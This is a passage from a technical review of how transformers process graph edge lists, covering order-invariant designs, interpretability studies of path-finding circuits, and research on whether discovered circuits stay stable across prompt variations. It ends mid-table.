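A canonical order needs one run and no retraining, but the chosen order may not suit the task. Here, the first edge of the route comes last, and a model that misreads this list will now give the same wrong answer every time. Murphy and colleagues mention a study in which ordering nodes by personalized PageRank gave lower accuracy than a random order, but the same kind of ranking helped GPT-3.5 in experiments by Ge and colleagues. A canonical order is probably safest when it matches the lists the model was trained on, as the sorted lists nearly did for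 G1.

Sorting by name works only if the names stay fixed. If the answer must not depend on node names either, the program has to renumber the nodes by a rule that uses only the links between them, a task called graph canonization. This is at least as hard as deciding whether two graphs are isomorphic, because two graphs are isomorphic exactly when their canonical forms are identical. No known algorithm solves either problem in polynomial time for all graphs.

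In practice, the difficulty of the computation depends on the graph's symmetry. According to *Equivariance via Minimal Frame Averaging for More Symmetries and Efficiency* (2024), a standard algorithm can run in nearly linear time on graphs without symmetries, but its running time grows factorially in the worst case, which occurs on highly symmetric graphs. The computation should rarely be an obstacle for the small graphs in most prompts.

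The question also refers to nodes, which creates a subtler problem. In the undirected version of the running example, s and c occupy identical positions, so an algorithm that uses only the graph may number them either way. The graph's text would be the same in both cases, but the starting node's number in the question would differ. To avoid this, the program has to mark the start and goal before computing the canonical form.

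For path questions, one can combine a rule with a small average. Suppose that a program lists the directed example breadth-first from s and numbers the nodes as they appear. The only free choice is which of a's two outgoing edges comes first, so there are two possible texts:

- (1, 2), (2, 3), (2, 4), (3, 5)
- (1, 2), (2, 3), (2, 4), (4, 5)

Translating the model's answers to these two texts back to the original node names and then averaging them makes the result independent of both edge order and node names, with two runs instead of 2,880. The program could instead always pick the text that comes first in numerical order, which would be a canonical form. *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) proves that every suitable choice of orders to average over defines a canonical form, and vice versa. The number of texts can still grow quickly, since a node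 with d outgoing edges allows d! ways to order them. Starting the list from s also does part of the search for the model.

### Building invariance into the model

The remaining approach changes the model so that edge order has no way to enter. Egressy and Stühmer convert an existing language model for prompts that contain a set, such as answer options. They remove the ordinary positions and the causal mask, then add back only the local information that the model needs:

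- **Positions** restart at the same number in every element of the set. For an edge list, s a, a b, b t and a c would all have positions 0 and 1, and the question would continue from 2.
- **The mask** lets all prompt tokens attend to each other, except that tokens in one element of a set cannot attend to those in another. The a and the b of the edge (a, b) would see each other and the question, but not the tokens of (s, a).

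Reordering the elements doesn't change any token's position number or the set of tokens it can attend to, so its vector stays the same in every layer. The answer's tokens therefore attend to the same collection of vectors, and the output doesn't change.

The researchers also tested the intermediate steps. The table gives Gemma 2B's accuracy in percent on ARC-Challenge after fine-tuning. In the last column, a question counts as correct only if the model answers it correctly under every order of the options.

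| Mask | Positions | Average over orders | Every order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Ordinary | 55.2 | 23.7 |
| Causal | None | 35.7 | 14.8 |
| Prompt tokens all see each other | Ordinary | 57.6 | 27.5 |
| Prompt tokens all see each other | None | 32.1 | 32.1 |
| Prompt tokens all see each other | Restart in each option | 51.3 | 51.3 |
| Options cannot see each other | Restart in each option | 57.8 | 57.8 |

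Removing only the encoding or only the mask leaves a large gap between the columns. Removing both closes the gap, but the model then ignores word order and scores little better than guessing, at 25%. The last two rows differ because, without the special mask, the model cannot tell which words belong to the same option, like a reader who knows all the sources and targets in a graph but not how they pair up.

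Across five base models and four benchmarks, the converted models beat the originals' average over edge orders in 18 of 20 comparisons. They also beat voting over all orders in 16 of 20, using a single run instead of one per order. The conversion requires fine-tuning. Exact invariance also required 32-bit arithmetic, because at lower precision the rounding errors depend on the order in which the computer adds numbers.

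Egressy and Stühmer suggest representing a graph as a set of edges but did not test the idea. Their proposed attention mask could make long paths harder to follow, because edges could no longer attend to each other directly. Information could pass between edges only through the question's tokens, since attention runs both ways between those tokens and every edge.

Three other designs take the edges out of the text. *GL-Fusion* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) and *UniGTE* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) represent each node by a single token. Vajda's GTLM keeps the full text of every node. In all three, nodes can attend to each other in both directions.

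| Model | Positions | How the edges enter |
|---|---|---|
| GL-Fusion | All nodes share one position | Each node's vector receives a combination of its neighbours' vectors |
| UniGTE | All nodes share one position | An added term in the attention score, based on distance in the graph and descriptions of the edges |
| GTLM | Restart at zero in each node's text | An added term based on distances, random walks and edge directions |

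With a shared position, the distance between any two nodes in the sequence is zero, so the rotary encoding leaves their queries and keys unrotated relative to each other. In UniGTE and GTLM, the attention score then has the form

score(i, j) = (ordinary score with local positions) + b(u, v)

where u and v are the nodes to which tokens i and j belong, and b depends only on the graph. In GTLM, b is zero within a node, which helps the model tell a node's own words from those of others. The description of UniGTE is inconsistent on one point. The text says that node tokens can also read the task description, while the formula for the mask blocks this. Neither version depends on the order of the nodes.

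GL-Fusion instead adds a step from graph neural networks to some of the transformer's layers. If x is a node's vector and h is the combined information from its neighbours, the layer replaces x with

x + tanh(w·x) h

The weights w start at zero, so the added step has no effect at first, and training introduces it gradually. Yang and colleagues report 100% accuracy on node degrees and 99.8% on edges, compared with 44.9% and 74.6% for the best results with graphs written as text. This comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of invariance, because GL-Fusion also receives the links in a form that is much easier to use.

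The same reservation applies to Vajda's results on GraphQA, where GTLM reached 90% accuracy on finding shortest paths and 99% on deciding whether one node can reach another. A program computes the distances between nodes beforehand and supplies them through b, so much of the answer is already in the input. Accuracy was only 57% on counting edges and 31% on counting triangles, and b does not give those counts as directly.

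GTLM's best evidence comes from the task in which the model follows references between records. Its accuracy stayed flat from 1,000 to 64,000 tokens, while the accuracy of the same base model, trained the same way on plain text, fell sharply. GTLM's design guarantees that record order has no effect, but it doesn't guarantee high accuracy on long inputs. Here too, though, the distances in b may contribute by helping the model find the right record.

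Rezaee (2026), in *The Illusion of Replacement*, reviewed 186 papers on language models for graphs, tables, molecules and other structured data, and found that researchers in several fields had added specialized components back after text alone proved insufficient. GL-Fusion, UniGTE and GTLM fit this pattern, and avoid the edge-order problem by not reading an edge list. Of the four designs, only Egressy and Stühmer's would keep the edges as text. All four require access to the model's weights, so people using a commercial model through its public interface can only change the prompt or combine several answers.

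## Circuits found in transformers that read edge lists

Researchers have studied the internals of several transformers that read edge lists, most of them small models trained only on graphs. Nearly all of these models were trained on shuffled lists. Fewer researchers varied the edge order when they analysed the trained model, so it is often unclear which parts of a circuit still work when the edges are reordered.

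### Climbing a tree from the goal

Brinkmann and colleagues trained a transformer with six layers, one attention head per layer and 1.2 million parameters on shuffled edge lists of 16-node trees. On 15,000 new trees, it wrote the whole path from the root to the goal leaf correctly 99.7% of the time. The model cannot write down intermediate steps, so at each fork it must work out in a single pass which branch leads to the goal.

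In the first layer, the head copies each edge's source into the position of its target. The researchers checked this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read information from an activation. They scored the probes by F1, which is 1 when a probe makes no errors. Probes trained to recover the whole edge from the target's position had an F1 of 0.11 before the first layer and 1.00 after it. At the source's position, F1 rose only from 0.13 to 0.19. The first layer also copies the goal to the positions from which the model predicts the path, where F1 for the goal rose from 0.03 to 1.00.

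The other five heads, which Brinkmann and colleagues call deduction heads, can then search up the tree from the goal. Each one takes the node that the previous layer brought to the final position, finds the edge whose target is this node, and copies that edge's source. In the running example, layer 1 would bring the goal t, and layers 2 to 4 would bring b, a and s, so the first step must be a. The search covers at most five edges, one for each layer after the first.

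To test this account, the researchers used causal scrubbing, a form of activation patching in which the replacement should carry the same information if the hypothesis is right. Here, the head in layer ℓ should write the node that is ℓ − 1 edges above the goal, so they swapped its output between trees that share that node. They then computed how much of the model's performance survived:

(L_scrubbed − L_random) / (L_model − L_random)

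The three terms are the prediction errors of the model with swapped activations, of uniform guessing and of the intact model. The result was close to 100% for paths of up to five edges. On longer paths, the heads in the first four layers still mostly fitted the description, but those in the last two layers did not, and the swaps made the model give wrong answers with confidence.

### Register tokens and path merging

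For longer paths, the model also climbs from other nodes at the same time, at its register tokens. These are positions with no other use, such as commas, or source tokens whose content the first layer has already copied elsewhere. Each register takes a node as a subgoal and climbs from there. In the last layers, the final position copies a register's path that overlaps with its own and so moves up several edges at once. Brinkmann and colleagues call this path merging.

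One tree in the paper has root 9, goal 11 and two branches:

- 9 → 1 → 5 → 13 → 15 → 0 → 6 → 12 → 10 → 11
- 9 → 7 → 8 → 14 → 4 → 3 → 2

The model has to choose between 1 and 7. By the end of layer 4, the final position has climbed three edges, from 11 to 6. A register that started from 6 could by then hold 0, 15 and 13, and one that started from 13 could hold 5 and 1. Merging both paths would identify 1 as the right first step. (The subgoals here are only an illustration.)

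Two experiments support this account. A probe reconstructed the subpath expected at each register after layer 4 with an F1 of 0.93. The researchers also replaced the registers' activations with those from other trees. This had no effect on paths of up to four edges, a minimal effect at five, and a significant effect on longer paths, which the model cannot solve by climbing from the goal alone. The registers did not account for all of the model's predictions on long paths.

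Part of the rest comes from a fallback in the last two layers, where the heads attend to every edge except those that leave the current node. Each attended edge lowers the logit of its target and raises the logit of its source. The logits of the current node's children are therefore not lowered, and those of children with children of their own are raised. The logits of leaves elsewhere in the tree fall, while for the other nodes the two effects roughly cancel. As a result, the model favours children of the current node that are not leaves. The fallback sums contributions from the whole list, so edge order should have little effect on it.

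### What depends on position in the tree model

The first-layer head finds an edge's source by position alone. Its weights match each target's position with the one just before it. This works for every edge order because reordering the edges doesn't change which positions hold sources and which hold targets. The deduction heads match node names, so they can find an edge anywhere in the list.

Brinkmann and colleagues recorded the registers' subgoals over 1,000 trees and found that each register tended to store a particular node. Position 36, for example, usually stored node 6. It stored another node if 6 was a leaf or had not yet appeared in the list, since the causal mask hides later tokens. This tendency comes from the weights, which match the register's position with the names of particular source nodes. What a register stores can therefore change with edge order or node relabeling.

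This analysis used only lists that run from the leaves to the root, level by level. Shuffling very rarely produces such a list. The tree above has two edges on each of its six upper levels and one on each of the other three, so 2⁶ = 64 of its roughly 1.3 trillion possible edge orders run from leaves to root.

This order also suits the registers. Each edge takes three tokens, including its comma, so a register at position 39 comes after 13 complete edges. In a leaf-to-root list of the tree above, the two edges listed after the register are the ones that leave the root. The register can therefore climb as far as 1 or 7, which is all the model needs to make its choice. In a random order, any two edges could come after the register, and if one were in the middle of a branch, the register could not climb past it.

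Brinkmann and colleagues acknowledge the restriction. In preliminary observations, they found that the model uses similar mechanisms under other orders, with minor variations such as different register tokens. This is very plausible for paths of up to five edges, because the search from the goal doesn't need the registers. For longer paths, the model's high accuracy on shuffled lists shows that it can usually still find the path, but they don't report measurements of how the registers and their subgoals change.

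### Merging sets of reachable nodes

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) used random edge orders in both training and analysis. Their graphs are directed and have no cycles, but unlike trees, they can contain several routes to the same node. The model must name the next node on a path to the goal. The researchers measured difficulty by lookahead, roughly the number of steps the model must search before it can tell the right branch from the others. They built their training graphs so that simple shortcuts would fail, and a six-layer model trained on them was almost perfectly accurate.

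Because the edges come in random order, they removed the causal mask, so every token can draw on the whole list.

They hypothesize that each node's token stores the set of nodes reachable from it, and that each layer merges overlapping sets. On a path s → a → b → t, the first layer can record at s that it leads to a, and at b that it leads to t. Later layers merge these sets until the set for s contains t. The number of steps covered can double with each layer, whereas a deduction head adds only one step. The model may also store, for each node, the nodes that lead to it.

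To test this, the researchers rebuilt the circuit separately for each of 2,000 inputs, 100 for every lookahead from 1 to 20. The procedure was:

1. Change each attention weight to zero or to a large value, and keep those that clearly affect the prediction or a later important weight.
2. Find out what each of these weights depends on, by replacing a node name with an unused one or by deleting the position information of one token.
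3. Link the operations into chains that run from the input to the prediction.

They accepted two kinds of merge. In a token match, a head links two tokens whose sets contain the same node name. In a position-based merge, it uses positions to find a node one step away from a token's set. In the list s a a b b t a c, for example, a head can link the first b to the second by name, and the second b to t because t is in the next slot. Positions are reliable because the edges always occupy the same slots in the input. Reordering the edges among those slots doesn't affect how a token match works, but a position-based merge then has to use different positions.

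An input counted as explained if every node on the path had an unbroken chain of merges carrying its information to the final token. Saparov and colleagues conclude that path merging explains "almost all examples" for the trained models. As a control, they ran the same analysis on an untrained model and did not find the algorithm. Since both kinds of merge count, the share of inputs explained doesn't measure how much of the circuit depends on position.

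The criterion is also weaker than a test of faithfulness, because the analysis discards attention operations that fit neither merging nor copying from nodes reachable from the start or goal. A complete chain shows that the model could have used path merging on that input, but it doesn't rule out other methods, and the researchers allow for additional heuristics. Many merges failed to join the largest sets available, which may be why a model trained on lookaheads of up to 12 handled 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

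Rebuilding the circuit for each input avoids the main weakness of the tree study because it doesn't use one edge order to represent all the others. But the 2,000 circuits come from different graphs, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of edge order. The circuit analysis also covers only models without a causal mask, so it is uncertain how far the results apply to ordinary language models, which have one. The researchers also trained masked models with rotary encodings, and these had similar trouble learning to search larger graphs.

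### Edges stored at separators

Other models store each edge at the token that ends it. Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, trained transformers to solve mazes on a grid. Each cell is a node, and each open passage between neighbouring cells is an edge. The text lists the edges in random order, each as four tokens (a cell, a link symbol, the other cell and a semicolon).

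Of the two six-layer models studied, "Stan" uses learned position vectors and solved 96.6% of mazes, while "Terry" uses rotary encodings and solved 94.3%. In the first layer, three of Stan's eight heads and all four of Terry's gather the two cells of an edge at its semicolon.

Stan's heads also specialise by content. One attends more to cells whose coordinates have an even sum, another attends more to those with an odd sum, and the third assists. Neighbouring cells always have one even sum and one odd sum, as (4, 4) and (4, 5) do, so each edge has one cell for each of the first two heads. The order of the two cells therefore doesn't matter.

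Until about position 100, Stan's attention heads at an edge's semicolon attend to that edge's two cells, which are 1 and 3 tokens back. After that, in every input the researchers examined, they attend to the previous edge's cells, 5 and 7 tokens back. If an edge moved from early in the list to beyond position 100, Stan would therefore store it at the next edge's semicolon instead of its own.

Spies and colleagues trace the original pattern to Stan's position vectors, whose queries and keys match at the right distances. The shift may be a flaw rather than a strategy, since taken literally it leaves the last edge of a long list without a semicolon. The training set also combined fully connected 5 × 5 mazes with sparsely connected 6 × 6 ones. A loop-free maze connecting 25 cells has 24 edges, or 96 tokens, so positions above 100 probably occurred less often in training. Stan also fails on lists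 with more edges than any in its training set.

Spies and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders to see what the models store at the semicolons. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation as a combination of a few "features" from a large set, and these are often easier to interpret than the activation itself. Terry has a single feature for each edge. Stan uses two, one specific to the edge and one that appears at semicolons in general. The researchers suspect that Stan doesn't fully separate an edge from its position.

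They then switched on the feature for an edge missing from the list at every semicolon and checked whether the model acted as though the passage were open. In Stan this worked in 35% of cases, so later layers can respond to an edge's feature away from its normal place. Because the researchers changed all semicolons at once, the test doesn't show whether changing one would be enough, or whether some work better than others. Adding edges in this way generally worked better than removing them.

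Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Journey*, found the same kind of storage in two-layer models that predict shortest paths in undirected graphs with up to 10 nodes. They reshuffled the edges, swapped endpoints and relabeled the nodes for every sample, in both training and testing, and accuracy reached 99.42%. In the input, a special token follows each edge. In the second layer, some heads attend to the tokens after edges that contain the current node, and others attend to the tokens after edges that contain the target.

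The researchers reshuffled and relabeled each graph 100 times, keeping track of which edge was which. They found that the vectors at the edge tokens correlate with the positions given by a known method that places closely linked edges near each other in space. This method uses the line graph, which has one node for each edge of the original graph and links two nodes if their edges share an endpoint. The researchers then wrote a program that uses these distances, without a neural network, to pick each next node. It found the shortest path in 99.32% of cases.

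This correlation may seem hard to square with the causal mask, since the token of the first edge cannot contain anything about the rest of the graph. But a simple calculation suggests that joining each edge's two nodes could produce much of it. Suppose that an edge's vector is the sum of two node vectors, and that different node vectors are at right angles and have length 1. The inner products for the undirected running example are then:

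| | s–a | a–b | b–t | a–c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **s–a** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **a–b** | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **b–t** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **a–c** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Off the diagonal, this is the adjacency matrix of the line graph. The researchers looked for structure in the vectors' principal components (the directions in which the vectors vary most), which depend only on the inner products. A link to the line graph would therefore appear under every edge order, even if no edge token used information from any other edge.

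### Tracing individual predictions

In *Uncovering Graph Reasoning in Decoder-only Transformers with Circuit Tracing*, Dai, Lo and colleagues (2025) used a more general method. They trained small five-layer models on edge lists, then trained transcoders to imitate the models' MLPs with units that are easier to interpret. Circuit tracing follows a prediction back through these units to the input tokens.

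In one example, the model has to go from node 4 to node 7 and predicts 5 as the next step. The trace shows the model combining information from the edges (4, 5) and (5, 7), which the researchers call token merging. In graphs with 40% of the possible edges, the model merged many relevant edges in the first two layers. In graphs with 60%, it relied more on the third layer. The researchers attribute this difference to density, but denser graphs also have longer lists, in which the edges of a path tend to be further apart. Changing only the edge order would distinguish between the two explanations.

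The paper neither describes the order of the edges nor varies it. Such a test is more important here because the model partly memorized the large fixed graph from which its training graphs were taken. Given only a node's number, it could output the node's neighbours. In one setting, its paths consisted of edges from the large graph more often than edges from the list in the prompt. A model like this could appear insensitive to edge order because it relies on memory instead of the list. The models in the tree study could not rely on memory in this way, since every tree was new.

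*GraphGhost* (Dai, Long and colleagues, 2025) begins with a similar five-layer model, which found 98% of paths correctly. In the paper's example, the third layer merges information about nodes 4 and 5 into a representation of the edge between them, which the model uses at the final token to predict 5. It again looks like the model is joining an edge's tokens, though later than in the models above.

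The rest of *GraphGhost* is about pretrained Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek-distilled models answering questions in mathematics, logic and science. The prompts contain no edge lists, and the "graph" is the network of influences between tokens inside the model. The researchers combine the traces of many prompts into one graph that contains every link found in any of them. They identify each item by its token and layer, such as "the" in layer 20, and ignore the token's position in the text. They do not vary the edge order for their small model either. Even if they did, the combined graph would hide an effect of position, because node 4 would count as the same item at the start of a list and at the end.

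### Attention to graphs in pretrained models

In *SLASH the Sink*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a "sawtooth" pattern of attention in some middle-layer heads of general models such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. They compared this pattern with a matrix that has a 1 wherever two tokens belong to edges with the same source node, and concluded that the models reconstruct the graph internally.

To make the pattern visible, they grouped the edges by source, so the running example becomes (s, a), (a, b), (a, c), (b, t). Tokens from edges that share a source are then also next to each other, so a head that attends mostly to nearby tokens would produce a partly similar pattern. The method for choosing heads guards against one version of this problem, attention concentrated on the diagonal, but scattering the edges and checking whether attention still follows the source would be a stronger test. The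 matrix also links (a, b) with (a, c) but not with (b, t), so it leaves out the relation that matters most for finding a path.

*Attention Mechanisms Perspective* (2025) is less favourable, concluding that models' attention across nodes does not match the ideal structural patterns. Both findings can hold if only some heads follow the graph. Liu and colleagues also report that attention to the first token dilutes the signal. Their method, SLASH, reduces this attention in selected layers and redistributes it to the other tokens in proportion to the attention they already receive.

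They also state that language models "are robust to edge permutations", without a citation. The closest evidence is a comparison of ungrouped with grouped lists. The table gives accuracy in percent, with the ungrouped list first:

| Model | Cycle | Bipartite | Hamilton path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.5 → 66.3 | 24.3 → 29.3 | 29.8 → 29.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with SLASH | 66.8 → 68.0 | 54.8 → 63.0 | 32.0 → 31.8 |
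| Qwen3 8B | 31.5 → 38.0 | 17.5 → 19.0 | 15.5 → 19.3 |
| Qwen3 8B with SLASH | 84.3 → 89.8 | 59.3 → 53.5 | 31.8 → 31.8 |

Grouping raised the unmodified Llama's accuracy on cycles by almost 10 points, which contradicts the statement. The scores are consistent with a test set of 400 graphs. At that size, this difference is well beyond chance, though several of the smaller ones are not. Liu and colleagues also write that grouping makes the task easier. They show that SLASH still helps when the list is ungrouped, which is a different kind of robustness from scoring the same on both lists. SLASH did not consistently reduce the accuracy gap between grouped and ungrouped lists, and it widened the gap for both models on the bipartite task.

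Not all the gains from SLASH are evidence that the models used the graph better. On Hamilton paths, Qwen scored 31.8% with both lists, and so did Llama with the grouped one. The models would get identical scores if they gave the same answer to every question.

Another comparison suggests that order can have a larger effect. GraphWiz, a version of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on graph problems, scored 81.4% on Hamilton paths in the main results and 60.6% on ungrouped lists. If the main results used grouped lists, which is unclear from the paper, order changed the score by about 21 points. On cycles and bipartite graphs, its scores differed by less than two points between the two sets of results.

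### Binding, matching and storage

The studies differ most in how they treated edge order during the analysis:

| Study | Order in training | Order in analysis | What depends on position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brinkmann and colleagues | Shuffled | Leaves to root only | Joining of tokens, choice of registers and subgoals |
| Saparov and colleagues | Random | Random, with a circuit for each input | Some of the merges |
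| Spies and colleagues | Random | Random | Distance at which heads find an edge's cells |
| Cohen and colleagues | Reshuffled for every sample | 100 reshuffles per graph | Which edges a token can draw on |
| Dai and colleagues and *GraphGhost* | Not described | Not varied | Not tested |
| Liu and colleagues | General pretraining | Grouped by source, with an ungrouped comparison | Visibility of the attention pattern |

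Despite these differences, most of the small models first bind the two ends of each edge in one place, either the target's position or a separator. Ma and Sojoudi (2026) give a formal reason for this step in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*. In their basic task, a model reads an edge list and names the one node that a given node leads to. A single attention layer can find the given node's name in the list, but the answer is in the next token. They prove that the size of a one-layer model, measured as heads × vector width × numerical precision, must grow with the number of edges, up to the order of N² for N nodes. With two layers, a size on the order of N log N is enough for a complete depth-first search that writes out its steps.

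In their construction, the first layer only copies information from the preceding token, so each target's position holds both ends of its edge, as in the tree model. This requires no positional information except which token came just before. They also prove that a model with k layers, for k of at least 3, can search 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead, which is 9 steps for six layers. This exponential growth resembles the merging of reachable sets more than the deduction heads' climb of one step at a time.

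After binding, the models mostly find edges by content. Deduction heads, the token-matching step in path merging, and the heads Cohen and colleagues found for the current node and the target all match on a node's name. This works wherever the edge is, provided the token doing the matching can attend to it. The position-based merges are an exception.

Storage depends more on position than the search rule does. In the tree model, the register at position 36 tends to use node 6, but can do so only if that node has appeared earlier in the input. In Stan, an edge's place in the list determines which semicolon holds it. Reordering the edges can therefore change which tokens hold a model's intermediate results without changing its search rule.

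## Whether a change in the form of the input changes the circuit

Studies of graph-reading models mostly do not settle whether changing the edge order changes the circuit. On other tasks, researchers have compared circuits after rewording a prompt, using rarer words or swapping two names. None of these experiments uses graphs, so they bear on edge order only by analogy, which is closest when the same words appear in a different order.

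### Measuring the overlap between circuits

The usual measure of similarity between two circuits is the Jaccard index. It is the overlap that Li and Subramani computed for components, here applied to connections:

J(C₁, C₂) = |C₁ ∩ C₂| / |C₁ ∪ C₂|

If one circuit consists of connections 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another of connections 3, 4, 5 and 6, they share two of the six connections and J is 0.33, although each circuit has half its connections in common with the other. J also depends on the size of the circuits. Two random circuits that each contain 5% of a model's connections have an expected J of about 0.03, compared with about 0.18 if each contains 30%.

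Like the correlation of importance scores, J needs a baseline from repeated searches on the same kind of prompt. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) distinguish three kinds of variation in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*. Resampling variance is the change in the circuit when new prompts are drawn from the same distribution. Rephrasing variance is the change when the prompts are reworded. Sample-wise variance is the variation in the faithfulness score from prompt to prompt, which can be large.

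CEAP reduces how much circuits vary when the prompts are resampled by improving how the search scores connections. The standard method moves the input in small steps from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, then multiplies the total change in a connection's activation by the average effect of such changes on the output. This overrates a connection whose activation changes mainly where the output barely responds to it. CEAP instead multiplies change and effect at each step and adds up the products. With four samples of 1,000 prompts per task, CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other at least as much as the standard method's did.

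### Different templates, different connections

To study rephrasing, Wu and colleagues used templates for subject-verb agreement, where the model must continue a sentence with a singular or plural verb. They identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 prompts and compared all pairs. In GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits within each group and almost none across groups. Circuits also depended on the template in two other tasks and in Pythia-160M.

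Researchers usually average importance scores over prompts from several templates, assuming that a model has one circuit per task. Wu and colleagues reject this assumption, arguing that a comprehensive circuit may be unattainable because a task can be written in countless templates. Changing a circuit found on some templates could then have unpredictable effects on others.

However, the templates differ in syntax as well as wording. After "The senators like to watch television shows and", the next verb has to agree with the first noun, so attention must carry information from "senators" to the end. After "The teachers the parents", the next verb has to agree with "parents", which is already the last word. A model could therefore need different connections for these two sentences even if it applied the same rule of grammar. Shuffling an edge list doesn't change the syntax in this way.

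The paper tests whether a circuit works on another template with one pair of prompts of these two types. The two circuits had 712 and 754 connections and a J of 0.126, so they shared 164 connections. Two random circuits of those sizes would share about 17. The test measures the probability of the correct verb forms minus that of the wrong ones. On the "teachers" prompt, this difference was 0.120 for the full model but −0.224 with the circuit from the "senators" prompt, which means that the circuit gave the wrong forms a higher probability. On the "senators" prompt, the difference fell only from 0.353 for the full model to 0.257 with the circuit from the "teachers" prompt. One pair of prompts cannot show how often such transfers fail.

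Overlap is also not always near zero. Wu and colleagues compared templates for Python code in models trained to have mostly zero weights. This sparsity might have forced the models to use one circuit for all templates. On a task about closing quotation marks, the average J between templates was 0.31 for one sparse model and 0.37 for an ordinary model with similar performance. Both values are far above chance, but the sparse model's was lower, so there is no sign that sparsity merged the circuits.

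Sample-wise variance turned out to be mostly a problem of arithmetic. The researchers define unfaithfulness as

U = |1 − Q_circuit / Q_model|

where Q is the change in the preference for the right answer between the corrupted and the clean prompt. If Q is 0.11 for the circuit and 0.01 for the model, U is 10, although the two differ by only 0.10. On one prompt, U was 0.27 with 31 connections but rose to about 80 with a larger circuit. Wu and colleagues therefore recommend adding up Q over all prompts before dividing. The same problem could make a circuit look unfaithful under an edge order that leaves the model nearly undecided.

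### Different connections, the same function

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits that look different also work differently. Their main task was copying, in which the correct answer after A B C D … A B C is D. They kept the layout fixed and varied only how common the tokens were in the training data. They sampled each of five conditions (four frequency bands and a mixed control) three times for each of five Pythia models, which gave 75 circuits.

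The repeated samples provide a baseline. In Pythia-1.4B, J was 0.385 for circuits from the same frequency band and 0.366 for circuits from different bands. Across the five models, this gap ranged from 0.013 to 0.032. The gap was statistically reliable, but most of the variation between circuits was present even within a band.

The researchers then tested whether circuits found under one condition also work under another. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits from the two lower frequency bands scored 92% on prompts from the two higher bands, while circuits from the higher bands scored 72% on prompts from the lower ones. This difference may not reflect specialization, because the low-frequency circuits were larger and contained many of the other circuits' connections.

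A more precise test starts from a core of connections found in all five conditions and adds those found in only one. If the added connections do something special for that condition, they should help much less elsewhere:

transfer efficiency = average accuracy gain on the other conditions / accuracy gain on their own condition

In Pythia-1.4B, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 points on their own condition and by 73.3 points on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. The lowest transfer efficiency for any model was 81%. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

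The connections found in all five conditions retained 71% of the full circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. Adding every connection found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in all models above 70 million parameters. The models seem to have several interchangeable routes for the same information, and small differences in the prompts affect which one the search keeps.

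This pattern is easy to miss because many studies keep all outgoing connections of any component that has at least one connection in the circuit. Under this looser test, the accuracy of the smaller core rose by 22 to 85 points, so an incomplete circuit could appear nearly faithful.

Interchange interventions gave evidence that doesn't depend on the circuits. The researchers replaced the residual stream at the final position with the one from another prompt and checked whether the model then gave the other prompt's answer. Models with more than 70 million parameters gave that answer at least 94% of the time. The rate differed by at most 0.4 percentage points between pairs of prompts from the same frequency band and pairs from different bands.

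A test that finds no difference is informative only if it could have detected one. As a positive control, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from a memorized table, depending on the first token. Seven models learned to do both. In six of these, disabling attention heads in the later layers damaged only copying, and disabling the MLPs there damaged only the memorized answers. The same search and transfer tests detected the two mechanisms in all six.

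The table compares the control with two changes to the copying task. The last column gives each circuit's accuracy under the other condition as a share of its accuracy under its own condition.

| What changed | J, same condition | J, different conditions | Accuracy retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token frequency (Pythia-160M) | 0.59 | 0.56 | 98% |
| Ten intervening tokens removed (Pythia-160M) | Not reported | 0.54 | 97% |
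| Rule for the answer (control models) | 0.79 | 0.21 | 58% |

The control test compares two candidate answers, so guessing would give about 50%. The second row is closer than the first to a change of edge order, because removing the tokens changes how far back the model must look. The circuits still transferred almost completely.

The study did not test whether circuits specialize by token position. Its search keeps or removes each connection at all positions at once, so it would miss two conditions using the same connection at different positions. A supplementary check found only tiny differences between bands in how the importance of shared connections was distributed over positions, but the layout was fixed. Reordering edges moves the relevant tokens, so this limitation matters more for edge order than for token frequency.

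A replication on subject-verb agreement also found broad transfer across frequency bands, with efficiencies of 94% to 99%. This time the low-frequency circuits were not consistently larger, and the difference between the two directions of transfer reversed in four of five models. This supports the idea that circuit size caused the earlier asymmetry.

### Whether the two studies conflict

Wu and colleagues changed the template, mainly measured circuit overlap, and concluded that a task may not have a single circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the template fixed, changed token frequency, and measured both overlap and function. They found many circuits with the same function. Both can be right, since a model could use one mechanism for rare and common words but different mechanisms for different sentence structures.

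Token frequency also had a much smaller effect, lowering J by at most 0.032, whereas the circuits for the two template groups in GPT-2 small had almost nothing in common. The template result looks more like the control with two rules. It makes different mechanisms plausible, but establishing them would require transfer tests between the template groups on many prompts. Successful transfer across token frequencies doesn't show that transfer would succeed between templates.

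According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, Sun showed that circuit stability across inputs predicts generalization, but likewise did not test whether unstable circuits function differently. Stability could help predict when a model will fail to generalize, even if it can't be used to determine how many mechanisms the model has. Within each model they studied, Bayat Makou and colleagues found almost no correlation between overlap and transfer.

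### Rewording the prompt

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models that grade text, falls between these extremes. For a baseline, the researchers split the prompts into random halves and compared the circuits found on each. They then reworded the instruction, for example from "how grammatically acceptable is this sentence?" to "Rate the grammatical acceptability of this sentence". In a second variant, they also renamed field labels, such as "Sentence:" to "Input:". The table gives J in percent for the 100 highest-ranked connections.

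| Model and task | Two halves of the data | Reworded | Reworded, labels renamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 75.6 | 67.6 | 50.0 |
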